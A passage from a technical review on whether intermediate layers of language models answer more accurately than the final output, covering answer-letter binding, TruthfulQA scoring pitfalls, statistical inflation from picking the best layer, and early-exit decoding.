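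The median removes only the shift that all prompts share. Halawi and colleagues drew new examples for each prompt, so a preference for the last example's label would vary between prompts and remain in the scores. If that preference enters only in the later layers, it lowers those layers' accuracy even when every example is correct.

The main result, overthinking, still appeared on most of the datasets without calibration, although GPT-J's early layers were then much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline.

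### Why answer letters appear late

A multiple-choice prompt usually asks for a letter, so the model has to work out which option is right and also which letter stands for it. Matching the option to its letter is called symbol binding. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, located the two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to predict which option the model would choose on easy science questions. The probes could already decode the choice in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but at the words that introduce the answer they could do so reliably only in later layers.

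Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random, keeping the option texts in the same order, to test whether the probes had detected the option or its letter. In the middle layers, the probes at the line break still identified the chosen option's position but could not predict its new letter. In the late layers, the probes close to the answer predicted the letter but no longer the position.

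A logit lens at the last position of the prompt would miss the model's earlier choice because that choice is stored at another position and is not yet represented as a letter. Because these probes detect the model's own choice, right or wrong, they show that the model settles on an option early but not that its early choice is more accurate than its output.

Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the answer letters through the 32 layers of Olmo 7B Instruct. They ran the same question with the options in two orders, so that the right letter was "A" in one run and "B" in the other. They then used activation patching, copying the hidden state at the last position from the "B" run into the "A" run. Copying the state decisively changed the answer to "B" at layer 24, but under the logit lens the chosen letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. They suggest that information may need a couple more layers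 before it shows up as a higher score for a token.

The model takes even more layers to settle on unusual labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, it first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the labels in the prompt only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions by letter, accuracy can stay near chance for about the first three quarters of the layers and then rise steeply, whether or not earlier layers had already determined the answer. This format makes the middle layers look worse than they are and can hide an advantage over the final output that would appear if the model answered the same questions in words.

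Answer letters can also give a layer a false advantage. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a fairly strong bias toward "A" at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A layer that always chose "A" would score 40% on a test where "A" was correct 40% of the time, without using the questions. To prevent this, they put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, which limits such a layer's score to 25%. The fake-news study assigned "real" and "fake" to the letters at random for the same reason.

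An experiment by Halawi and colleagues shows that middle layers can beat the final output without favouring the correct answer, which is why the chance level matters here. The researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film-review task and gave the model consistently wrong examples. The middle layers still beat the final output but were no better than chance, so the final output must have been below chance, presumably because the model had learned the reversed letters. The prompt did not explain what the letters meant, so a layer that had not yet used the examples had no information about which letter was right.

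### TruthfulQA and its three scores

Experiments on factual accuracy often use TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues wrote its questions to elicit false answers that models are likely to give because people often write them. Larger models did worse in several model families. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer. If late layers push a model towards familiar phrases, a middle layer should be most likely to outperform the final output on questions like these.

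But the way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also favours that result. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Selecting questions that a model's final output gets wrong puts that output at a disadvantage compared with any other way of answering, even random guessing. The effect should be weaker for other models, since they share only some of GPT-3's errors.

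In the original multiple-choice version, the model does not see the options. The experimenter computes the probability of each reference answer separately, as a continuation of the question. To score an intermediate layer this way, one has to decode it at every token of every answer. Researchers use three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer is more probable than every false one.
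- MC2 is the true answers' share of the probability that the model gives to all the reference answers, averaged over questions.
- MC3 measures whether the true answers are more probable than the false ones.

Descriptions of MC3 are somewhat ambiguous. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) does not specify how to score a question when only some of the true answers score higher than the false ones. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing the whole set of true answers with the wrong ones. The example below, for one question with two true and two false answers, counts answer by answer, so MC3 is the share of true answers that score higher than every false one.

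| Layer | Best true answer | Other true answer | False answers | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 30% | 25% | 35%, 10% | 0 | 55% | 0 |
| Final | 40% | 5% | 35%, 20% | 1 | 45% | 50% |

The middle layer is more truthful according to MC2, and the final layer according to MC1 and MC3.

Another problem with MC2 is that a layer unable to tell true answers from false ones might beat the full model. TruthfulQA has on average 3.47 true and 4.12 false answers per question, according to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), so a layer that gave all of them the same probability would have an MC2 of about 46%. Da Silva and colleagues measured 41% for the final output of LLaMA-7B.

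A layer with little information would not treat all answers equally, because they differ in length. If it spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, each additional token would divide an answer's probability by 50,257, and the shortest answers would receive almost all the probability assigned to the answer set. A middle layer's MC2 therefore depends on how sharp its predictions are and how long the answers are, as well as on which answers it favours. Some published DoLa scores also have their own length bias.

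MC1 has a lower chance level, about 20%, but it depends only on which answer scores highest for each question. Chuang and colleagues call it more sensitive to fluctuations than the other two metrics. With 817 questions, an MC1 score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Some TruthfulQA results use other scores. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) shows the model the options, gives it five worked examples and checks whether it produces the right letter. Results in that format also depend on symbol binding, so a layer-by-layer curve could differ considerably from an MC1 curve on the same questions.

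### Scoring well without knowing the facts

Showing the options also lets a model do well by picking the odd one out, because many reference answers are paraphrases of each other. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, acknowledges this and introduces a version with one true and one false answer per question. The post argues that models had not exploited the flaw much, because nearly all of them did better on the new version, which has no extra options to compare. This is weak evidence, since guessing gets 50% with two options and only about 20% with five. The post's other evidence is that the old and new scores are closely related across models.

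Memorisation is another possible shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used web searches and a language-model judge to look for test questions, and found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online with their answers. Across the benchmarks it examined, models tended to be more accurate on questions that were online. Training optimises the final output, so memorised answers may well raise its score more than a middle layer's.

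Even in the two-option version, the wording of the answers gives clues about which is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without seeing the questions, it separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Removing the negation count lowered this to 62.5%. They also cite a language model that reached 83% after fine-tuning on the options alone. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model can recognise some statements as false without the question.

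The main clue is an opening negation, which the project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. Choosing the answer that opens with a negation, and guessing at random when neither or both do, would give an accuracy of 50% + (25% − 6%)/2, or 59.5%. A constant preference for "No" can therefore raise a layer's accuracy above chance on TruthfulQA, though not on a balanced dataset. A middle layer that favoured "No" more than the last layer does could score higher without containing more knowledge.

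Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception, so the imbalance comes partly from the subject. They removed the pairs that contributed most to it, leaving 476 of 790. In this subset, the six features barely distinguish true answers from false ones. If a middle layer's advantage disappeared in this subset, that advantage probably came from the wording.

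## Choosing the layer: how searching for the best one inflates the gap

A 32-layer model has one final output and 31 intermediate readouts. If an experimenter scores every layer and reports the best intermediate one, the earlier layers get 31 chances at a lucky score and the final output gets one. So the best intermediate layer will usually beat the final output even if all the layers are equally accurate.

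### The best of 31 layers

Suppose a test has 500 questions and every layer, including the last, has a true accuracy of 60%, which is what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On these 500, each layer's measured accuracy varies around 60% with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

If the layers' errors are independent, the highest of 31 such scores averages 2.06 standard errors above the true value. The final output scores 60% on average, so the best intermediate layer beats it by about 4.5 points.

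Real layers tend to get the same questions right, because each hidden state contains the previous one plus an update. An easy set of questions then raises all the scores together, and only the remaining variation lets one layer beat another. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the expected gap is

2.06 × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, the gap is about 2 points. Correlation makes the gap smaller but no less frequent. With 32 interchangeable layers, the final output has a 1 in 32 chance of scoring highest, so some intermediate layer scores higher than it about 97% of the time, ignoring ties.

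Many of these gaps would also pass a significance test. If a layer chosen in advance is exactly as accurate as the final output, it will still appear significantly better in about 2.5% of standard paired tests at the 5% level. Testing the best of 31 layers instead raises that figure to about 26%.

This is the worst case, because layers near chance rarely score highest. If only eight intermediate layers come close to the final output's accuracy, the expected gap falls to 3.1 points for independent layers and 1.4 points at a correlation of 0.8. If one layer really is ten points better than the rest, the experimenter will nearly always pick it, and the search adds almost nothing to the gap. In the comparison of SimLens with the logit lens, the one-point advantages of the best layers over the full model could easily come from the search. The search could explain the nine-point advantage on BoolQ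 only if the test had as few as about 125 questions and the layers were independent.

The search also raises the chance level. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, worked out the expected score of the best of t random guessers on n questions:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) Σ k · [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

The sum runs over k from 0 to n, and F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right. On 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno applied the formula to a search over prompts, usually 200 per task. Of 255 results that beat ordinary chance, 56 did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. With 31 layers and 100 two-option questions, the best layer would average about 60% by guessing, or somewhat less if the layers' guesses are correlated.

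Two studies measured the inflation by choosing the layer on separate data as well as on the test data. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, trained probes on the successive stages of six models that classify recordings of brain activity. Most of their scores are AUROCs, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and initialisation, picking the stage by its test score gave a result 0.034 higher on average, and at most 0.191 higher, than picking it on validation data. In 9 of the 36, the intermediate stage picked by test score beat the output, but the one picked on validation data lost to it by more than 0.01. In 11 others, the advantage remained when the stage was picked on validation data.

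The 0.034 probably overstates the inflation, since the stage that scores best on validation data can be the wrong one. For one model on an Alzheimer's dataset, the intermediate stage's advantage fell from +0.006 to −0.139, but the test recordings came from only four people. On average, the best stage's true score lies between the results of the two rules.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) found much less inflation. It probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task and 12 layers to choose from. The best layer's score was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the score under held-out selection, depending on the task.

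### A different layer for each dataset

Inflation grows when the experimenter chooses a layer separately for each small group of questions. If the 500 questions are split into ten tasks of 50, each layer's score on a task has a standard error of 6.9 points. Even if every layer's true accuracy is still 60%, choosing the best of 31 layers for each task gives an average advantage of about 14 points when the layers are independent, or about 6 points when their correlation is 0.8. Halawi and colleagues avoid this problem in their GPT-J averages by using layer 16 for all 14 datasets.

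A recent result on outlier detection is also subject to this inflation. Zhou and Akoglu (*When Less Compute Is More*, 2026) studied three transformers that find unusual rows in a table by comparing them with reference rows. They applied each model's own prediction head to its intermediate layers and reported that stopping at the best layer improved detection by 4.7% to 7.3% on average. But for each dataset, they used the same test labels to choose the best layer and to score it. They call this the oracle layer and present it as a reference point, not as a usable method.

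Their other comparisons show how much of the gain depends on this choice. These are the average AUROCs on OddBench, a collection of 690 datasets:

| Model | Full depth | Best single layer for all datasets | Best layer for each dataset | Router without test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 0.740 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.761 |
| ICLAD | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.809 | 0.776 |
| TACTIC | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.747 |

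Using the best single layer for every dataset gains at most 0.006, even though Zhou and Akoglu also used test labels to choose it. For TACTIC, that layer is the last one. Nearly all of the oracle gain therefore comes from changing the layer between datasets.

Part of that gain is real. The router in the last column, a small network that Zhou and Akoglu trained on synthetic tables to pick a layer without seeing the labels of the dataset it is applied to, achieved 18% to 34% of the oracle gain on OddBench. The rest could be luck or real differences that the router missed, and these results are not enough to tell which. Choosing the layer on half of each dataset's labelled rows and scoring it on the other half would separate the two.

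Zhou and Akoglu also have evidence of a mechanism. When they put outliers among OutFormer's reference rows, the average oracle gain rose from 7.3% to 20.9%, and the router's gain rose too. In another test, they planted a near-copy of an outlier among the reference rows. Deeper layers relied more on the copy and became worse at identifying the original as an outlier, a pattern that luck in choosing the layer doesn't explain.

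### A different layer for each question

The inflation is greatest when an experimenter counts a question as solved if any layer has the right answer. Eight independent random guesses among four options will include the right one 90% of the time. Correlated layers amount to fewer independent guesses, but the number depends on the model and the questions, so a formula can't supply the chance baseline.

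Wrong answers that the model did not give can serve as decoys for comparison. Suppose the right option is A and the final output is B, so that C and D are the decoys. If A ranks first at some layer in 180 of 200 such failures, and C and D each do so in 170, the right answer's rate is only 5 percentage points higher than a typical decoy's. The right answer's position among the options should also vary, as in the experiments of Wiegreffe and colleagues. For open questions, the decoys should be plausible answers of the same type, as in the test by Ruscio and Thompson.

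Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched a much larger space. For each maths question, they tried many ways of skipping or repeating a model's layers and rewarded the search when the answer was right. On the easiest of five difficulty levels, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 26.9% to 87.8%. On the hardest, it rose from 1.3% to 41.8%. A random guess is far less likely to be right on these problems than on a four-option question. But the search gets many attempts at each question and needs the right answer to identify a successful one. Li and colleagues used the search only to show that successful layer sequences exist. They then trained a router to predict a sequence from the question alone, and report that it improved accuracy.

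*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich et al., 2026) repeated the work on six models. It confirmed that such a search finds many successful sequences, but found that the router's gain came from fixing the format of the answers. A single fixed sequence, chosen on validation questions and applied to every input, gained more than the router did. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the router's first choice on every model was the ordinary order of layers. Its top five sequences together still solved more questions, but that count again treats a question as solved if any of the five is right. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the sequences fit the position of the right answer rather than its content.

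### Selection without the right answers

Choosing a layer without labels can also distort the results if the signal used to choose it is related to the errors. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) demonstrates this with conformal prediction. A conformal predictor returns a set of answers, using labelled calibration data to make the set large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, called its coverage. An early-exit method might calibrate every layer to 90% coverage and stop at the first layer whose set is small enough to be useful.

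A version of their counterexample shows why this fails. Suppose each question has two possible answers. Each of five layers returns only the wrong answer on 10% of inputs and both answers on the rest, and these 10% groups don't overlap. Each layer then has 90% coverage. But a rule that stops at the first layer that returns a single answer stops only at mistakes, so it is wrong on 50% of all inputs.

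Habib and Shihab tested the same procedure on eight combinations of task and model, using two small language models from the BERT family. With a target of 0.90, the naive method had an average coverage of 0.814, and their correction raised this to 0.901. The correction gives each candidate answer its worst score from any layer so far, then calibrates a single threshold on the worst scores over all layers. An answer excluded at one layer stays excluded at later layers, so a set returned early contains the full-depth set, which has the required coverage.

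With the correction, the average run took 71% as long as a full pass, compared with 51% for the naive method. The correction helped little when the model had to choose from a whole vocabulary. The sets then contained 7,162 to 9,620 tokens on average, and nearly all examples ran through every layer.

The same problem affects methods that pick the most confident layer for each question. If layers sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence, the method will tend to pick those layers. The accuracy of the answers it selects therefore can't be inferred from the accuracy measured at each layer separately.

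### Different layers with equal performance

*BLADE* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the identity of a selected layer can mean little. Its method trains a probe to judge, while a model is writing out its reasoning, whether the text so far is enough to reach a correct answer. If the probe judges that it is, the method ends the reasoning. An automatic procedure chooses the four layers that the method reads.

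Fu and colleagues ran that procedure ten times on the same data split. On Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, each run chose four layers, and two runs shared fewer than one on average. The overlap (shared layers divided by all layers either run chose) averaged 0.12, compared with about 0.07 for two random sets of four. But the probes' AUROC hardly changed across runs, averaging 0.871 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

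They suggest that the relevant information is spread redundantly over many layers, and warn against treating the selected layers as mechanistically critical. When many layers do about equally well, small chance differences decide which one scores highest. An experimenter who claims that layer 16 in particular is more truthful should therefore repeat the selection on resampled sets of questions and report how often layer 16 comes first.

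### How to make the comparison fair

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions, then score it once on another. The candidates should include the last layer, and paraphrases of a question should stay on the same side of the split. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes choosing among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, so that the choice could not bias scores on the evaluation sets.

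Splitting 500 questions in half raises the standard error from 2.2 to 3.1 points. Nested selection avoids much of this loss of precision. Acharya and colleagues divided their examples into three parts, chose the layer on two, scored it on the third, and rotated the parts so that every example was scored once. The three rounds can choose different layers, so the score measures the selection procedure rather than any one layer.

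A layer chosen on one kind of data may fail on another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation data to choose layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, for two lie detectors. With these layers, both detectors were weak or near chance on most evaluations, so the main results used later layers chosen with role-play data. A detector that does poorly at a layer chosen on held-out data may therefore still work at another layer.

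Experimenters can also understate a difference by choosing a new layer for each condition. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much worse probes trained on textbook-style medical text did on text in other styles. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 with the best layer for each style, but by 0.160 with one layer chosen on textbook text alone. Someone without labelled examples in the new style can only use the layer chosen on textbook text.

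An experimenter who tunes the prompt, the threshold or any other setting for the intermediate layers should also tune it separately for the final output. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model with 32 billion parameters could report where a vector had been added to its hidden states. At the same setting, a probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model's own answers 37.7%. When the researchers selected the setting that suited the model's answers, those answers reached 89.6%.

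In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on a model's output confidence and on its hidden states to predict whether its answer would be correct. He chose the hidden layer using a separate part of the calibration data. The hidden states did worse than output confidence in the two smallest of five models (0.64 against 0.82, and 0.59 against 0.80) and better in the other three. The 95% intervals were separate only for the largest model (0.86 against 0.64).

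Once the layer is fixed, a paired test should compare it with the final output on the same questions, because the two accuracies alone are not enough to judge the gap. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which exactly one of the two is right. Suppose the intermediate layer gets 310 of 500 questions right and the final output gets 300, a gap of two percentage points. If the layer alone is right on 40 questions and the final output alone on 30, the exact p-value is 0.28. If those counts are 15 and 5, the gap is the same but the p-value is 0.04.

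McNemar's test does not allow for a search over layers. An experimenter who has no separate data for choosing the layer can use a permutation test on the maximum instead:

1. For each question and each intermediate layer, record +1 if only that layer is right, −1 if only the final output is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.
2. Average these values for each layer, divide by the standard error, and keep the largest result.
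3. Toss a coin for each question. On tails, reverse the signs of that question's values at all layers together. Then recompute the largest result.
4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result is at least as high as the real one.

Reversing the signs is the same as swapping the intermediate and final answers. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses sign reversals to compare pairs of layers and notes that this preserves the dependence between repeated measurements. Reversing the signs for all layers together also preserves the correlation between layers, so the test does not treat 31 similar layers as 31 independent attempts.

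*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied this correction when searching 32 layers for where a model uses information about demographic identity. Had it relied on average effect sizes alone, without correcting for the search and for clusters in the data, it would have identified three wrong locations.

Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the accuracy of every layer, which lets readers see whether an advantage extends over a range of layers or comes from a single peak. A broad advantage is more convincing, but neighbouring layers share much of their state, so an advantage at ten consecutive layers is far from ten independent confirmations.

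## What the last layers add on ordinary prompts

Ordinary prompts contain no false examples, mistaken opinions or instructions to lie. If intermediate layers are more accurate than the final output on misleading prompts, that gap is more informative when the same layers show no gap on ordinary ones. Researchers first measured how accuracy changes with depth on ordinary inputs because they wanted to save computation. If an earlier layer already gives the answer, the network can stop there, a technique called early exit.

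### Repaired and spoiled answers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to image-recognition networks, at points where the network had done between 15% and 90% of its computation. They froze the network and trained only the added classifiers on the true labels. They say a network overthinks an image whenever one of these classifiers already has the right label. They call overthinking wasteful if the final answer is also right and destructive if it is wrong. Only the destructive kind matches what Halawi and colleagues later called overthinking.

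The final classifier of one of the networks, VGG-16, was right on 58.6% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. At least one of the network's classifiers, internal or final, was right on 75% of the images, but the best single internal classifier scored only 59.3%. In each of the other three networks, the best internal classifier scored below the final one, by 1.0 to 5.7 points.

The two results are compatible because stopping early also loses answers that the later layers would have corrected:

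accuracy with early exit − full accuracy = share repaired − share spoiled

Using an early answer in place of the final one repairs the output if the early answer is right and the final one wrong, and spoils it if the early answer is wrong and the final one right. Measures of destructive overthinking count only the repairs. VGG-16's first internal classifier was right on 24% of the images, including 3% that the full network got wrong. Stopping there for every image would repair 3% of the outputs and spoil about 38%.

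Guessing uniformly at random among 200 classes would explain little of the 16-point rise to 75%, since six such guesses would include the right class only 3% of the time. But if a network's predictions switch between two or three plausible classes, they will include the right one much more often by chance.

A practical exit rule has to identify, without the labels, the inputs that an internal layer gets right and the final layer gets wrong. Kaya and colleagues stopped at the first classifier whose top-class probability exceeded a threshold. Correct internal answers that the final layer overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so the rule usually passed over them. Early exit still raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 0.1 to 1.8 points at whichever threshold scored best. One network gained 0.7 points even though its best internal classifier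 was 5.7 points worse than the final one, so exiting at different layers for different inputs can help slightly even when no single internal layer beats the final one.

The gap between intermediate and final accuracy was far larger on inputs built to mislead. Kaya and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to label any image with a small white square in one corner as a dog. The fourth internal classifier was right on 87% of these images and the final output on 12%, although the network scored 92% on clean images.

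### How an exit rule can beat its oracle

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) replaces the confidence threshold with an accuracy threshold. The network exits at a layer if that layer was right often enough on held-out images where it had similar confidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a four-layer network with this rule scored 71.81% while using about half its layers, compared with 71.64% for the paper's "oracle".

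This oracle is given the network's final answer, not the true label. It exits at the first layer whose answer matches the final layer's, so it saves as much computation as possible without changing any answer, and it repeats all the final layer's mistakes. Any exit rule that corrects more of the final layer's answers than it spoils will be more accurate. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute their result to destructive overthinking, and if both figures come from the same trained networks, exiting early must have corrected more answers than it spoiled.

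The size of the effect is less certain. The 0.17-point difference is 17 images in a test set of 10,000, and the rule's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.30 points over three training runs. Elsewhere the paper gives the full network's accuracy as 71.24%, which should equal the oracle's if the runs were the same. The variation between runs therefore seems larger than the advantage. In an eight-layer version of the network, the rule reached at most 73.97%, below the full network's 74.85%.

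### Confidence thresholds in language models

A language model has to decide when to exit for each token it writes. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, use the rule

stop after layer i if c(i) ≥ λ, otherwise compute layer i + 1

where c(i) is a confidence score and λ a threshold. Their most effective score was the probability of the top token minus that of the runner-up. They also tried the similarity between consecutive hidden states, and a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's choice matches the final one.

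In the Canberra example, this difference is 0.24 after layer 8, 0.64 after layer 16 and 0.46 after layer 24. If the model checks the difference after each of these layers, a threshold of 0.2 stops it at layer 8 with "Sydney", and a threshold of 0.5 stops it at layer 16 with "Canberra". A threshold of 0.7 lets it run to the end, where it again answers "Sydney". Raising the threshold can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the best threshold depends on how often later layers correct an answer or make it wrong on the prompts being tested.

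Schuster and colleagues tested the rule on T5, a model with eight layers in the part that writes text. When summarising news, an oracle that stopped as soon as a layer's top token matched the final choice used an average of 1.53 layers per token. Its summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 38.32 for the full model. Early layers usually agreed with the last one, but Schuster and colleagues had trained the model to predict the next token from every layer, while most language models are trained to predict it only from the last.

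The method aims for output about as good as the full model's. Users set a tolerance for lost quality, and the method picks a threshold that keeps the average loss within that tolerance with 95% probability. With a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it used an average of 1.73 layers per token for summaries. When calibrating against reference texts, it counts any improvement over the full model as zero loss. In one example of such an improvement, a lower threshold gave a summary that differed more from the full model's but was closer to the reference.

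### Newer models and layers that training left alone

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested early exit mainly on models without special training for it, released between 2023 and 2025. They used 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks and compared every layer with the last in three ways:

- the cosine similarity of the hidden states, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular
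- the cosine similarity of the logits, decoded with the model's own output matrix
- the overlap between the ten highest-ranked tokens

In Llama 2 7B, from 2023, similarity to the last layer rose early and smoothly. In Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models, it stayed low through most of the network and rose steeply near the end.

To test how this affects accuracy, Wei and colleagues computed the final logits in advance and let each model exit at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to them. For each model and benchmark, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than five points. The table gives the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

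| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% → 24% | 0.00% | 53% → 53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% |
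| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% |

The search accepted any loss up to five points, so the sizes of the losses are not very informative. Accepting these losses saved strikingly little computation. Llama 2 7B skipped about 1.5 of its 32 layers per token on MMLU. Llama 3 8B skipped about one layer every 17 tokens and still lost two points, or two questions out of 100. In a longer answer, one changed token can alter everything after it.

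These figures, which Wei and colleagues describe as an upper bound on what early exit can save, are a bound only for rules that require similar logits. A layer can have the same top token as the last one while its other logits are quite different, and T5's oracle needed only the top token to match. Decoder mismatch may also affect the figures. In Qwen2 7B, logit similarity was low or negative for most layers, even though the lists of top tokens began to overlap in the later ones.

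The study doesn't directly test whether earlier answers are more accurate, because all three measures use the final output as the standard. An earlier layer that was right where the final output was wrong would score as dissimilar. Because the search was for the largest saving, the table can't show whether a stricter threshold would have raised accuracy.

The trend across generations is also less uniform than the title suggests. Wei and colleagues combine the saving and the similarity at each layer into a score,

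A(ℓ) = s(ℓ)^α · w(ℓ)^(1 − α)

where s(ℓ) is the similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, w(ℓ) is the share of layers skipped by stopping at layer ℓ, and α sets their relative weight. Averaged over layers, the score fell from 0.52 for Llama 2 7B to 0.46 for Llama 3 8B. But it rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.51 for Qwen3 8B, and the highest score of all, 0.59, went to GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025.

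Their evidence on training is more consistent. In saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B, the middle layers became less like the last one as training went on. In Qwen3 4B, the layers also came to resemble the final output later in the network in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. Longer training and chat tuning both seem to make the output depend more on the last layers, so an intermediate readout of a current chat model is a poorer guide to what the model will output.

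### What changes in the second half of the network

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. When the change was outside the first and last layers, the models usually still made the same prediction. The paper proposes that computation has four overlapping stages. The first joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. The second builds up features of the text, and probes become more accurate during this stage, although the logit lens shows little progress towards an answer. The third starts around the middle of the network and turns these features into candidate tokens. The fourth removes leftover features and sharpens the distribution.

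Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B in experiments that mostly used ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer, but it barely changed the computation for later tokens, so the second half mainly refines the choice of the current token.

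This refinement affects accuracy among the listed options only if it reorders them, and late layers do reorder them. Using the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the leading letter kept switching after the options had reached the top of the ranking, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer. A readout taken after the options reach the top but before their order settles would be in the right format but would often reflect a default preference for one option.

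The depth at which an answer appears also depends on the kind of word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, when the final prediction was a word like "the", it first reached the top of the ranking at about layer 5. Nouns and verbs did so at close to layer 20. When the models recalled a fact correctly, a one-token answer appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama, and the first token of a longer answer at about layer 25 in both. These averages for recalled facts include only facts that the full model got right, so they don't measure how often later layers overturn a correct answer.

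Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions. Csordás and colleagues found no such effect when they compared easier and harder maths problems, or questions that chain together different numbers of facts. However, Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which the final token became the top prediction, while Csordás and colleagues measured how strongly each layer influenced later computation. The correct answer to a hard question could become the top prediction at a later layer even if the same layers contributed as on an easy one.

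### Sums that appear only at the end

Arithmetic is a clear case where earlier readouts are worse. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the logit lens after each of the 44 layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". All numbers were 520 or less, so that each was a single token. The full model solved 97% of the additions with numbers below 100 and 79% of those with larger numbers.

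On the larger sums, the correct result began to rise in the ranking around layers 35 to 40, but the top-ranked token was usually not a number until layer 44. A model that stopped at layer 43 and printed its top token would therefore get almost none of these sums right. Scoring only the numbers would not make the middle layers accurate either, because before about layer 35 their highest-ranked numbers had little relation to the correct result.

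The delay on larger sums probably reflects real computation, rather than the logit lens missing a result that the model already had. On the smaller sums, the same lens showed the correct result from about layer 26 and ranked it first at around layers 32 to 34, so it can detect numbers well before the last layer.

An intervention by Baeumel and colleagues supports this. They replaced the output of one attention block at the last position with the output from a prompt that differed in one operand or in the operator. This disrupted the answer most in layers 12 to 19, where the model seems to bring in the operands and operator. Later layers use these to compute the result, so a readout from the middle of the network comes before the model has computed the answer.

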